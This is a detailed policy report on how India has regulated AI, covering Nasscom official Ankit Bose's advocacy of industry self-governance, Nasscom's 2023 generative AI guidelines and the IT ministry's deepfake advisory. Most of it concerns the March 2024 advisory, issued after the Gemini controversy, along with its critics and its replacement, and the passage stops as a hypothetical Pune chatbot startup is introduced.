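# Ankit Bose on industry self-regulation and government regulation of AI in India

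## Ankit Bose's position and what self-regulation means

Ankit Bose is the head of AI at Nasscom (the National Association of Software and Service Companies), the trade association of India's technology industry. Much of the job is persuading Indian companies to adopt AI. According to conference speaker profiles, Bose also advocates "self-governance", roughly the idea that companies should set and follow their own rules for using AI.

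The alternative to self-regulation is government regulation, and India has tried some of each. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY, or the IT ministry) leads AI policy. In March 2024 it issued an advisory asking companies to get government permission before releasing some AI models, then replaced it within two weeks. In November 2025 it published non-binding national guidelines, in which it concluded that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage.

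Nasscom has a direct interest in how India regulates AI. Nasscom (2024) counted over 3,000 member companies, in an industry that it valued at more than $250 billion. The members range from AI startups to multinationals and include global capability centres, the offices that foreign companies run in India for their own technical and back-office work. A startup with a new model would have to wait for any permission a ministry required, while a services firm that installs other companies' models in a client's call centre would care more about duties on deployment. Nasscom also lists policy advocacy among its purposes, "to advance innovation and ease of doing business". When one of its officials recommends self-regulation, the advice therefore comes from the side that would otherwise have to obey government rules, and it needs checking with that in mind.

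### What counts as self-regulation

People use "self-regulation" loosely, often to mean anything short of a new law. In a 2025 paper for IIT Madras that drew on interviews with more than a dozen experts, technology policy researcher Amlan Mohanty defined it more narrowly as companies voluntarily adopting principles, standards or frameworks without the threat of legal enforcement. Mohanty distinguishes it from co-regulation, where industry and government write and run the rules jointly, and from binding regulation, where government sets legally enforceable norms.

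Four conditions do most of the work in the definition:

- Participation is voluntary. Companies opt in. Government may offer them incentives, but it may not use legal authority to make them join.
- Nobody can enforce the framework in court, because it creates no legal rights or duties.
- Penalties are limited. A company that breaks its word may lose its reputation or its seat in an industry body, but it faces no civil or criminal penalty.
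- The measures are flexible, so that companies and industry bodies can fit them to a particular sector or type of firm and revise them as the technology changes.

Mohanty adds a fifth condition, that government and civil society should take part alongside industry, because outside participation makes a framework more credible. The same paper lists three types of self-regulation: voluntary commitments that several parties draw up together, voluntary technical standards such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, and the responsible AI principles that a company such as Infosys, Wipro or Google writes for itself. Companies usually write their own principles without outside involvement, so these would fail the fifth condition, but they would still be self-regulation in the ordinary sense.

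The first condition is also not clear-cut. Mohanty suggests that government could make voluntary commitments a prerequisite for public contracts. No law would compel a company to sign, but a company that depends on government work might feel that it had little choice. Whether the policy acts as an incentive or a requirement therefore depends a good deal on who the company's customers are.

Indian law offers the government several instruments, and much of the argument since 2023 turns on the differences between them.

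| Instrument | Who makes it | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Companies or their associations, sometimes with government help | Loss of reputation or membership, no legal penalty |
| Advisory | A ministry, by notice | Nothing under the advisory itself, though the ministry may say the company has breached an existing legal duty |
| Binding rule | A ministry, using powers that a statute gives it | The consequences that the rule and its parent statute lay down |
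| Statute | Parliament | The penalties or liability that the statute lays down |

Advisories are harder to classify. In an advisory, a ministry explains how it expects companies to meet their existing duties, but the advisory is not itself a law. Mohanty accepts that self-regulation can come through an advisory, provided that nobody can enforce it in court. An advisory that recommends good practice would qualify, but one that requires companies to seek permission first fails the condition of voluntary participation, whatever its formal status. The think tank Carnegie India (2024) says the March 2024 advisory "mandated compliance with immediate effect", which is inconsistent with voluntary participation.

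Companies take such a notice seriously largely because of safe harbour, the protection that Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 gives intermediaries from liability for what their users post. An intermediary is a service that stores or transmits other people's content, such as a social network or a search engine. The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules, set out the care an intermediary must take, and one that neglects those duties can lose its protection. A company that disregards an advisory under the IT Rules may therefore have to persuade a court later that it took enough care anyway. The intermediary category fits AI poorly, because a chatbot composes its answers and does not merely pass along what somebody else wrote.

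### What Bose has said

Bose's published remarks bearing on regulation are few and short: a phrase in a biography, a sentence of reported speech, and some lines in a newspaper interview that was mostly about investment and jobs. None mentions the March 2024 advisory. Other Nasscom officials have addressed regulation more directly. In *Firms coming forward to understand generative AI guidelines*, Sourabh Lele asked Ashish Aggarwal, the association's head of public policy, about Nasscom's guidelines and the regulation of generative AI. Aggarwal's answers are good evidence of Nasscom's views but weaker evidence of Bose's.

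The phrase in the biography dates from November 2024 at the latest, when Nasscom printed a speaker profile for its Confluence for Responsible Intelligence, a conference in New Delhi. The profile includes the statement that Bose "takes the lead in promoting ethical and responsible tech practices, advocating for self-governance". Foundry's *Ankit Bose*, a profile for a conference of chief information officers in September 2025, contains the same sentence. It also lists a degree in computer science from Mumbai University, a postgraduate qualification in AI from the University of Texas at Austin, and over 20 years in engineering, consulting and strategy. Given the shared wording, the two profiles almost certainly come from one supplied biography, which Bose presumably approved, and count as one piece of evidence. It is unclear from either profile what "self-governance" covers, or whether Bose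 wants it to replace binding rules or add to them.

At the November 2024 conference, Nasscom launched the Developer's Playbook, its voluntary framework for finding and reducing risks in AI systems. The schedule from Nasscom (2024) gave Bose ten minutes for welcome remarks on the morning of 21 November. The press release of 29 November has one sentence on Bose's view, a paraphrase in which Bose stressed that the Playbook builds on the continuing work of Nasscom's Responsible AI Hub to spread responsible practices in the industry. This shows support for a particular voluntary measure and partly clarifies the term "self-governance", but it is compatible with also wanting a statute for the most dangerous uses.

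Some of Bose's other public remarks simply promote business. The session at the 2025 conference was about balancing AI against return on investment. When Nasscom picked a new group of companies for its startup programme, Entrepreneur quoted Bose on the shift to "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks as well as produce text or images. Bose does not mention regulation in the quotation.

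On 17 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, Bose sat on a panel about balancing "innovation, security, and rights" in AI infrastructure, hosted by the data-centre company Sify and the internet policy group CCAOI. The Internet Society's *Building a Trusted and Resilient AI Infrastructure Ecosystem* (2026) lists the other speakers, including Abhishek Singh of the IT ministry, who had written the foreword to Nasscom's Playbook. According to its summary, the speakers as a group favoured strategies "that balance innovation with responsible implementation". Almost anyone in the field would agree with that view, and the summary does not attribute it to Bose in particular.

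On the sidelines that day, Bose told the news agency PTI that AI would change jobs in India more than it would cut them, because companies everywhere need people to deploy the technology and India has those people (Rediff, *AI provides huge opportunities to Indian firms; won't hurt business*, 2026). Bose also promised training for 150,000 AI developers within months and described working with the government on college curricula. Three days later, according to the programme from HCLSoftware (2026), Bose moderated a Nasscom panel on "sovereign AI", which here meant computing power, data and innovation under India's control.

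Bose's fullest statement came after the summit, in an interview with the Financial Chronicle that Deccan Chronicle published as *Returns On AI Investments Will Begin To Emerge Steadily As Adoption Deepens*. Asked about the government's role, Bose said it "must act as an ecosystem enabler" and gave examples that were all forms of help. Bose said the ₹10,000 crore (100 billion rupees) allocated to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, had set off work on Indian foundation models and expanded the supply of computing power. Bose also praised public bodies' training efforts and said that "given the pace of change, policies must remain adaptive".

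In that last remark, Bose may have meant that skills policy should keep up with the technology, since the sentence just before it is about training and the interviewer never asked about regulation. He may also have been taking a position on AI law.

Bose's comment on responsible AI came in an answer about what holds India back in scaling AI. After citing scarce data in Indian languages and scarce computing power, Bose discussed the need for skills beyond the engineering professions and added that responsible development and deployment "must remain central as startups and SMEs scale AI solutions" (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises). Earlier in the interview, Bose had called trust, safety and reliability critical once companies deploy AI at scale. Bose therefore regards safety as a real requirement, but does not say in the interview who should ensure that companies meet it.

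### The argument these statements support

Put together, the remarks fit a recognisable case for self-regulation, though Bose has supplied only part of it.

1. AI is changing quickly. This is Bose's own claim. Bose told the Financial Chronicle that AI is "moving faster than most people anticipated", and that software tools and processes change every few months.
2. Policy must therefore stay adaptive. The words are Bose's, with the doubt about whether they refer to regulation.
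3. Government helps most by supplying money, computing power and training. Bose says the government must be an enabler, and the examples are Bose's. That this is where it helps *most* is an inference.
4. Companies that deploy AI widely have to make it trustworthy. Bose says this too.
5. Companies should do that through their own voluntary frameworks. The profiles and Bose's support for the Playbook point this way, but no direct quotation from Bose states it.
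6. Companies are better placed than officials to write the standards. This step is inferred. Mohanty makes the argument, on the grounds that self-regulation draws on industry expertise and can change as the industry does.
7. Existing law should come first, and Parliament need not pass a separate AI statute now. This is Nasscom's position. CIO Insider reported it from the association's response to the November 2025 guidelines, in which Nasscom recommended using current laws, finding the actual gaps and amending for those.

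This set of views is often associated with the phrase "light touch," which Carnegie India uses for the IT ministry's approach. Bose's profiles use the term "self-governance," which means something slightly different. A light-touch regulator keeps existing law in force and adds binding rules where somebody shows a gap, so self-governance by companies would be one part of the arrangement.

The argument has a gap between the second step and the fifth. Speed is a good objection to a statute, because Parliament takes a long time to pass or amend one. It is a weaker objection to rules, which a ministry can revise under its existing powers, and it hardly applies to an advisory, given that the IT ministry issued one and replaced it within a fortnight. Anyone who opposes a permission requirement needs a further premise, for instance that waiting for approval harms companies more than it protects the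 public, or that officials cannot usefully judge a model before its release. Bose's interviews offer some support for the first premise. If India's advantage lies in deploying AI, and if many of the deployers are small firms, then a delay before release would hinder the work India does well. Bose has not drawn that conclusion in his published remarks.

Bose's statements on record also leave open how far self-governance should extend. Mohanty found that the prevailing view in Indian industry favours voluntary commitments as the base, with additional rules, guidelines or advisories possible for high-risk uses. Everything Bose has said on record fits that view, but it fits equally well with a stronger one, in which companies govern themselves in high-risk uses too. The two views would lead to different answers about an AI system that helps doctors make a diagnosis.

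## Voluntary guidelines and mixed government signals, 2023 to February 2024

On 5 April 2023 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament in writing that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", according to Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023). He accepted that AI raised ethical concerns but said government agencies had already begun work on standards and good practice. This position suited an association that wanted companies to write their own rules.

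Four weeks earlier, however, the same ministry had presented a plan for a Digital India Act to succeed the Information Technology Act of 2000 at a consultation in Bengaluru. The slides, MeitY's *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), include the "definition and regulation of hi-risk AI systems" through a legal framework and quality testing. The ministry also listed AI as one type of intermediary, proposed separate rules for each type, and asked whether intermediaries should have safe harbour at all, which may have mattered more to any platform company than the line on AI.

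The government seems to have held two positions at once, that it would not regulate AI and that it would do so through the Digital India Act. Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, described a U-turn from the first position in April to the second two months later, but this doesn't quite fit the dates, because the slides came before the statement to Parliament. The positions are compatible if Vaishnaw was ruling out only a law specifically about AI, and the new act was to be a general internet law with a chapter on emerging technologies. MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023) takes roughly that reading. Still, a company launching a product could not tell from the two statements whether it would one day have to submit it for testing.

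On 23 May, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, said that the Digital India Act would deal strictly with high-risk AI and that a first draft would come in the first week of June (Indian Broadcasting World, *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable innovation*, 2023). On 9 June he added that the government would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm" (Udayavani, *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm*, 2023). Mandal and Rishikaa (2025) wrote in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for lawyers, that the government had still not circulated a draft.

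In April 2023, Nasscom held a public consultation on the proposed act with the non-profit IT for Change and a research centre, with sessions on user harms and intermediary liability, according to its policy newsletter (Nasscom, 2023). It also began a series of members' roundtables on generative AI. Participants at a roundtable on 2 June complained that uncertainty about regulation was making compliance "a big challenge", according to Nasscom's summary (Nasscom, 2023). Nasscom published its own guidelines a few days later.

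### The generative AI guidelines of June 2023

Nasscom released the guidelines on 5 or 6 June (accounts differ) after consulting technology companies, AI researchers and practitioners, and people from universities and civil society. The guidelines cover generative AI, which Nasscom defined as technology that can create "artefacts such as image, text, audio, video". Its concerns included misinformation, intellectual property infringement and loss of privacy. Nasscom addressed the guidelines to organisations of any size in any location, including non-members.

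The duties differ by role. Fox Mandal's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI* (2023), a law firm's summary, and Business Standard's *Regulating AI* (2023), an editorial, give the fullest accounts:

- Researchers should follow privacy norms and disclose the goals, values and motivations of their projects, along with their methods, training data and tools. Nasscom also wants them to publish findings in open formats where they can. (The editorial assigns the disclosures to developers, but they concern research projects, so the law firm's version is more likely right.)
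- Developers should assess risks and keep internal oversight for the whole life of a system. They should follow data-protection and intellectual-property rules when they collect training data, audit for harmful bias, and test models for safety in regulated environments. They should also tell the public where their data and algorithms came from and what the system can and cannot do.
- Users should obey the terms of service, respect other people's rights and not spread disinformation.

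The disclosure duty is probably the most demanding of these for a commercial developer, but it exempts proprietary information. If developers decide what counts as proprietary, they could disclose very little about their training data and still claim to follow the guidelines.

Frontline reported that the document recommends measures including ethical reviews, validation and continuous monitoring after release, but that Nasscom did not intend it as an operational manual. A developer that accepted the duty to test for safety would presumably have to look elsewhere for which tests to run and what results were good enough. Nasscom planned later editions and, according to Communications Today, also planned to publicise the guidelines, write guidance for particular uses and expand its Responsible AI Resource Kit.

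None of that follow-up would involve checking whether anyone complied. A company that ignores the guidelines therefore faces no inspection, fine or lawsuit under them. On Mohanty's definition of self-regulation, it might lose reputation or standing within the industry, but only if someone noticed, and a company outside Nasscom has no membership to lose. Existing law still applies where it overlaps with the guidelines. For example, a developer that infringes copyright while training a model can be taken to court under copyright law, with or without the guidelines.

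MediaNama wondered at the time how, "if at all", companies would apply the guidelines. Anivar Aravind, a public interest technologist in Bengaluru, told Frontline that it was a good step for the industry to build its own principles. But Aravind wanted more attention to how companies deploy systems, because limited Indian data sets raise the risk of bias. This criticism is relevant to many Indian companies, which more often deploy models than build them.

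### Aggarwal's case against a new regulator

In July 2023, Ashish Aggarwal, Nasscom's head of public policy, described the guidelines to Lele as the first industry-led attempt at common standards for generative AI, which companies were adopting quickly. Rapid adoption is an argument for having shared rules early, but it doesn't by itself show that the rules should be voluntary.

Aggarwal added to that argument the same month, in response to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). On 20 July, TRAI recommended creating an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, to frame regulations and enforce principles of responsible AI. High-risk uses would carry legally binding obligations, while lower-risk uses would come under guidelines and ethical codes, according to Access Partnership's *The Key Policy Frameworks Governing AI in India*.

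According to Storyboard18's *AI regulations* (2023), Aggarwal called the intervention disjointed and disproportionate. Aggarwal said that AI needed supervision but that more laws or statutory bodies could create avoidable uncertainty for India.

Nasscom understandably found the proposal disjointed, since a telecom regulator was recommending an authority for AI in every sector while the IT ministry had its own plan based on user harm. Nasscom had raised a similar objection during TRAI's consultation, in a joint submission with the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a body Nasscom set up. They complained that the link to telecom policy was unclear in several questions, including one about how to define AI (Nasscom and DSCI, 2022).

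The word "disproportionate" is harder to justify, because TRAI reserved binding duties for high-risk uses, and the prevailing view in Indian industry also left room for extra rules on such uses. But Mohanty and Sahu (2024) found no support for a standalone AI law among the industry representatives they spoke to for *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a Carnegie India study based on seventeen interviews and other discussions. So Aggarwal probably objected more to the new authority and the statute behind it than to treating risky uses differently.

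Aggarwal's point about uncertainty is also weaker than it first appears. Nasscom's roundtable participants were already complaining of uncertainty in June, when India had no AI law. A new law creates doubt while officials draft it and courts first interpret it, but afterwards companies may understand their obligations better. The objection is strongest if the drafting drags on, as it did with the Digital India Act.

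Mehra, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, also advised waiting to pass a comprehensive law, because AI was changing quickly and India could first learn from Europe and the United States. But Mehra thought the government should worry less about stifling innovation, the industry's main objection to such a law, since fundamental AI development was happening elsewhere. Mehra thought the government should instead catalogue the specific harms that India might face, which existing agencies or narrow regulations could then address.

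Nasscom's members and guests discussed governance again on 19 October 2023, at its Generative AI Confluence in Bengaluru. Geetika Kambli, founder of the company Humanify, moderated a panel on governance, risk and compliance. Nasscom's short summary, *Responsible AI* (2023), reports that panellists wanted better methods of evaluating AI, more diversity of language and culture, and "clearer guidelines on downstream uses", meaning how a model is used once a business builds it into its own product. A parallel roundtable covered how executives could measure compliance.

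Nasscom does not record who made each suggestion, or whether the clearer guidelines should come from government or industry. Either way, four months after the June guidelines, some people in the field still wanted more specific instructions. (Bose chaired a different Nasscom panel that year, in June, on Nasscom's *Implications of Generative AI for BPM* (2023), where BPM is outsourced business processes such as call centres.)

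### The deepfake advisory of December 2023

By the end of the year, the government had partly moved away from Vaishnaw's statement. On 6 December, Chandrasekhar said in a written reply to Parliament, *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (MeitY, 2023), that the government knew emerging technologies needed a framework with "guardrails for ethical & safe use". For the time being, the government was relying on the Information Technology Act, the IT Rules and a new data protection act.

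Three weeks later the ministry issued an advisory that used the IT Rules against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The advisory probably dates from 26 December, the date the ministry gave in two replies to Parliament, MeitY's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024) and *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), though some accounts give 23 December. It was the ministry's second advisory on the subject, according to Kumar (2023) in *MeitY issues second advisory to intermediaries to comply with IT Rules*.

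The ministry directed intermediaries to tell users, at registration and at every login, what content the rules prohibit, and to warn them about criminal penalties. Platforms had to identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes, and give people a simple way to report them. They also had to comply with orders from the government's Grievance Appellate Committees, which hear appeals against platforms' decisions on complaints.

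The ministry presented the advisory as a reminder of existing duties. The IT Rules already gave a platform 36 hours to remove prohibited content after a court order or government notice, and 24 hours after a complaint from someone impersonated in a deepfake. But the ministry described some duties more strictly than the rules did. Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* (2023) explains that the rules require "reasonable efforts" to stop users from sharing prohibited material. In its summary of the advisory, the ministry told platforms to "ensure" that users do not break the rules, which no large platform can guarantee.

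The ministry also said that it was monitoring compliance and that an intermediary that failed to comply would "automatically" lose safe harbour. A platform could still dispute the loss in court if somebody sued or prosecuted it. Even so, the threat of liability gave platforms a far stronger incentive to deal with disinformation than anything in Nasscom's guidelines, which had asked users not to spread it.

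In another respect the advisory was close to what Nasscom wanted, because the ministry had used existing law against one identifiable harm and had not regulated the development of AI models. Debjani Ghosh, then Nasscom's president, recommended a similar approach in undated slides for SAI20, a forum of the G20 countries' national auditors. Ghosh proposed moving away from new laws and from regulating technologies, and towards "tech agnostic use case led regulation".

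### Nambiar and Ghosh on what to regulate

Rajesh Nambiar, Nasscom's chair and the head of Cognizant India, went further on deepfakes. In an interview on 9 January 2024 (Rediff Money, *Deepfakes*, 2024), Nambiar called them "a real concern" in a year of many elections and said that the government "will have to come up with certain regulations", in the Digital India Act or elsewhere. Nambiar wanted industry to help with ways to trace fakes and watermark AI-made content so that people or software can recognise it, but did not think that any of this would solve the whole problem.

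Ghosh sounded quite different at an event in New Delhi in February, arguing that India risked losing the benefits of AI by focusing too much on regulation. Ghosh cited an IBM finding that fewer than 35% of companies worldwide were using AI effectively, and said nobody yet knew what to regulate because the technology kept changing, according to CIOTechOutlook's *Overemphasis on Regulation Could Impede India's AI Growth* (2024).

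Ghosh's claim was wrong if taken literally, because Nambiar had named something to regulate five weeks earlier and the ministry was already acting on it. The claim is more plausible about AI models in general, since nobody could be sure which capabilities would matter in two years. Deepfakes are easier to regulate because impersonation and deception are familiar harms, and a law against them need not change with every new model.

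Ghosh also conceded that "we have to have a governance framework", but said that "at best you can regulate for the next five months", so the method of regulation would have to change. Ghosh suggested making regulatory sandboxes a mainstream form of regulation. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a company try a new product under supervision, usually for a limited time and with some rules relaxed, so that the regulator can see what goes wrong before writing permanent rules.

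However, a sandbox needs a regulator with the legal power to relax a rule, as well as an existing rule to relax. The regulator must also choose the participants and supervise the trials. This is in tension with Aggarwal's opposition to a new statutory body, although existing regulators could run sandboxes in their own sectors. Sandboxes would also do little about deepfakes, because people who use them for fraud will not apply to take part.

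To address the problem of speed, the ministry had proposed in its March 2023 slides a Digital India Act that would "evolve through rules that can be updated", so that Parliament would not have to amend the statute every five months.

Industry opinion was also divided. Nasscom preferred to rely on existing law, while Microsoft had called for new laws aimed at highly capable foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Mohanty and Sahu quote Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that "there has never been an industry that has successfully regulated itself entirely". Microsoft's support for new laws isn't disinterested, since a large company may find them easier to comply with than a startup would.

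On 20 February 2024, days after Ghosh's remarks, Chandrasekhar opened Nasscom's leadership summit in Mumbai by promising to release a draft regulatory framework for AI in June or July, with the aim of using AI for economic growth while addressing its risks. Asia Insurance Post's *Draft AI regulation framework to be released by July* (2024) reported that Chandrasekhar had shared plans for a first draft in May 2023 and that it had still not appeared. According to the same report, he had earlier preferred clear guidelines for platforms over controls at specific points in AI development.

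Mohanty and Sahu attribute the changing signals to disagreement within the government. They write that the IT ministry favoured a light touch, while a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had called for "proactive regulatory intervention" and another official thought the ministry was doing too little. Their interviewees were anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check the account, but it explains why a minister promised a consultative framework in February but the ministry asked companies to seek permission for some models in March.

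## The March 2024 advisory, its critics and its withdrawal

On 23 February 2024, three days after promising a draft framework for AI, Chandrasekhar accused Google of breaking Indian law. An X user had posted the answers that Google's chatbot, Gemini, gave when asked whether certain politicians were fascists. On Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Gemini answered that critics had accused him of policies that some experts called fascist, and it mentioned his party's Hindu nationalist ideology and its crackdown on dissent, according to Scroll. It was more guarded about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. (The Wire reported that Gemini had answered "yes" about Modi, but the reply it quoted only describes an accusation.)

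Chandrasekhar said the answer violated Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and several provisions of the criminal code. Rule 3(1)(b) lists the content, such as impersonation and deliberate falsehood, that intermediaries must try to keep users from posting. The rule fits the Gemini case badly because Google's own model, rather than a user, wrote the answer.

The next day Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. Chandrasekhar replied that "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law", Kalra and Vengattil reported for Reuters in *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing 'unreliable' AI tools* (2024). Within a week, the ministry asked companies to get permission for any "unreliable" model. *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), by the law firm JSA, traced the March advisory to both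 the Gemini row and the December advisory on deepfakes.

### What the ministry asked for on 1 March

The ministry sent the advisory to companies on a Friday evening and did not publish it, though copies soon circulated. In the text, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), it addressed "all intermediaries / platforms" and told them to do the following:

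- Make sure that AI on their services does not let users post or share content that is unlawful under Rule 3(1)(b), or break the Information Technology Act in any other way.
- Make sure that their systems, including any AI, do not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections.
- Get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before making "under-testing / unreliable" AI available to Indian users, and label its output as possibly wrong. The ministry suggested a consent pop-up for this warning but did not insist on one.
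- Tell users, in the terms of service and elsewhere, that they could lose their accounts or face punishment for dealing in unlawful content.
- Label synthetic text, audio, images or video that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, or embed a permanent identifier in it. The identifier should make it possible to trace the content to the service that produced it, or to the user or "first originator" behind it.
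- Comply immediately, and send the ministry a report on the action taken within 15 days.

Much of this extended the December advisory to AI tools. The permission clause was new and very broad. It covered "use" as well as availability, so it may have applied to products already on the market. It also covered any "software(s) or algorithm(s)", not only large language models.

### The ministers' clarifications

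At first Chandrasekhar defended the advisory as a change of policy. He said it signalled a regime in which "a lot of rigour is needed before a product is launched". He compared AI with cars and microprocessors, which companies do not sell straight from the lab. He accepted that the advisory was not legally binding but called it a sign of "the future of regulation", according to Kowatek's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches*, a repost of a TechCrunch report.

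By Monday 4 March, Chandrasekhar was narrowing the advisory, writing on X that only "significant" and large platforms needed permission and that startups did not. He also gave a new reason for the requirement, calling permission, labelling and consent an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers".

The same day, Vaishnaw, the senior minister, narrowed the advisory differently. He said it was for social media platforms and would not apply to platforms in healthcare or agriculture, according to The Wire (2024). He also said it was not a regulatory framework, only advice to "test your model before launching". This was a much weaker demand than the one in the advisory's text, because a company can test its own model without asking anyone's permission.

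### The objections

Startup founders were the first and loudest critics. Bindu Reddy, who runs Abacus AI, wrote that "India just kissed its future goodbye!" and that a company would now need approval even to deploy a small open-source model. Reddy expected forms in triplicate and thought the rule would help existing monopolies. Aravind Srinivas of the AI search company Perplexity called the advisory a "bad move by India". Pratik Desai, the founder of Kisan AI, had been training a low-cost model to recognise crop pests and diseases, and called the news "terrible and demotivating" after four years of work.

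The ministers replied to the founders that startups were exempt. Desai would have been exempt on two grounds, since Vaishnaw had also excluded agriculture. But the ministers had announced these exemptions in a post on X and at a press conference, and the text of the advisory still applied to everyone. It was also unclear which startups were exempt. At a legal roundtable for entrepreneurs, described in Mondaq's *A Roundtable on AI*, speakers pointed out that a "unicorn", a startup worth over a billion dollars, might also count as a large platform.

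The exemption also weakened the case for a permission requirement. The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, gave the example of Krutrim, an Indian chatbot that had launched shortly before. Krutrim also gave users inaccurate and invented answers, but it drew far less official attention than Gemini. If the danger is unreliable output, a company's size is a poor guide to it, although mistakes on a large platform reach more people. The group also reported warnings of a new "license-raj", the permit system through which Indian governments controlled private industry for decades after independence.

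Lawyers were more concerned about the ministry's powers. Apar Gupta, a digital rights lawyer, publicly asked Chandrasekhar which statute the advisory was based on. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, pointed out that the ministry had cited no law that let it demand prior approval, and an advisory has no statutory force of its own. The Internet Governance Project added that the IT Rules do not expressly count AI models as intermediaries or publishers, so a company might well have challenged the advisory in court.

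The ministers answered that the advisory wasn't binding, which largely conceded the legal point but left companies with a practical problem. The ministry had threatened prosecution for breaches of the Information Technology Act and the IT Rules, not for ignoring the advisory itself. Since neither the Act nor the Rules mention permission for AI models, a company that launched without asking would probably have broken no law by that alone. But if its chatbot later produced something unlawful, the missing permission could still have counted against it.

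The "insurance policy" argument was weaker. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, asked how the government could insure a company against a lawsuit by a private person. Sinha asked what law allowed officials to shield a platform from liability in return for seeking permission and, if they could, why startups should go without that protection. Chandrasekhar's claim that permission benefited companies was hard to reconcile with his claim that exempting startups was a relief to them.

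The advisory's wording was also a problem. Sinha noted that no law defined "undertested" or "unreliable" and that the scientific literature had no accepted meaning for them, which made real compliance almost impossible. Every large language model sometimes gives wrong answers, so the advisory, read literally, required permission for all of them. Neither the Act nor the Rules defined "platform" either. The ministers' clarifications addressed which companies the advisory covered but left it largely unclear which models it covered.

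The ministry had not published a test that a model could pass, and the advisory contained no application form, safety standard, deadline for a decision or right of appeal. According to Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models*, one suggestion was that developers might have to demonstrate or stress-test their products for officials. Chandrasekhar's comparison with cars fails on this point because a carmaker can read the safety standard before building the car.

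During the Gemini row, before the advisory came out, Gupta had also asked whether an independent body outside the ministry should hold the power to block online content, since a minister who controls it has political interests of his own. The permission clause made this concern more pressing, because a permission system with no published criteria would have let officials refuse a model for political reasons without saying so. Chandrasekhar was by then a candidate for the ruling party in the coming general election, and offence at what Gemini wrote about the party's leader had prompted the advisory. Neither minister addressed the concern in the clarifications of 4 March.

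### The case for the advisory

Some critics of the advisory's drafting thought the ministry was right to act. CeRAI's April 2024 essay *Beyond the AI Advisory* called the first version "timely", given the number of generative AI tools already in wide use and the approaching election. The essay's concerns were premature release, algorithmic bias and the viral spread of deepfakes. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* likewise called regulating AI for ethical use "the need of the hour", but found the advisory's legal basis uncertain.

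Misinformation was a real risk to the election. The Wire noted that the World Economic Forum had recently ranked India first in the world for the risk of misinformation. Nikhil Pahwa, the founder of MediaNama, warned that 2024 would be "the election of Deep Fakes" and concluded that officials should make technology policy carefully. His argument supports acting on deepfakes but hardly supports a rushed advisory.

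Chandrasekhar's best argument, as quoted by ThePrint, was that "nobody can escape accountability by apologising later". If a chatbot misinforms voters the day before they vote, a correction a week later does not help them, whereas a check before release might have. But the permission clause was aimed at the release of models, and much of the election risk came from people misusing tools already available. Labels and faster removal of deepfakes address that misuse more directly, and the ministry could ask for both without approving any models.

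### The replacement of 15 March

The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March, one day before the status reports were due. Two law firms give slightly different reasons for the change. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) points to ambiguities in the first version, while AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) presumes that industry concerns were the cause. Both probably contributed, since many of industry's complaints were about the ambiguities.

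| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Needed for under-tested or unreliable AI | Dropped |
| Report to the ministry | Due within 15 days | Dropped |
| Warning that output may be wrong | Label, with a pop-up suggested | Kept, with a pop-up or similar mechanism |
| Bias and elections | Platforms must not permit bias or threats to elections | Kept |
| Unlawful content | IT Rules and the Information Technology Act | Kept, and extended to all other laws |
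| Tracing synthetic content | Could extend to the "first originator" | "First originator" dropped, but metadata should identify a user who alters the content |
| Recipients | Eight large services | The same eight |

The recipients were Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube (for Gemini), Twitter, Snapchat, Microsoft and LinkedIn (for OpenAI), and ShareChat, according to Myind's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024). The ministry classes them as significant social media intermediaries, which are social media companies with more than 5 million users in India. The list supports the ministers' claim that they had only large platforms in mind. But the ministry again addressed the text to all intermediaries and platforms and, as AZB & Partners pointed out, included none of the 4 March clarifications.

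The second version was milder only in some respects. The duty to obey "other laws" is wider than before, and the tracing clause may be impossible to carry out. CeRAI's essay cites a consensus among technical experts that the person who made a deepfake cannot always be found, especially once the content leaves the platform. The essay also expresses doubt that anyone can comply with the clause on bias without technical guidance or benchmarks, because people disagree about what is fair. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, states that the second advisory expanded the consequences of non-compliance, but on 1 March the ministry had already threatened both users and platforms with prosecution.

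### A hypothetical Hindi chatbot

Suppose a startup in Pune with 40,000 users wants to release a Hindi chatbot in the second week of March 2024. Its founders know that the chatbot's answers sometimes include made-up facts.

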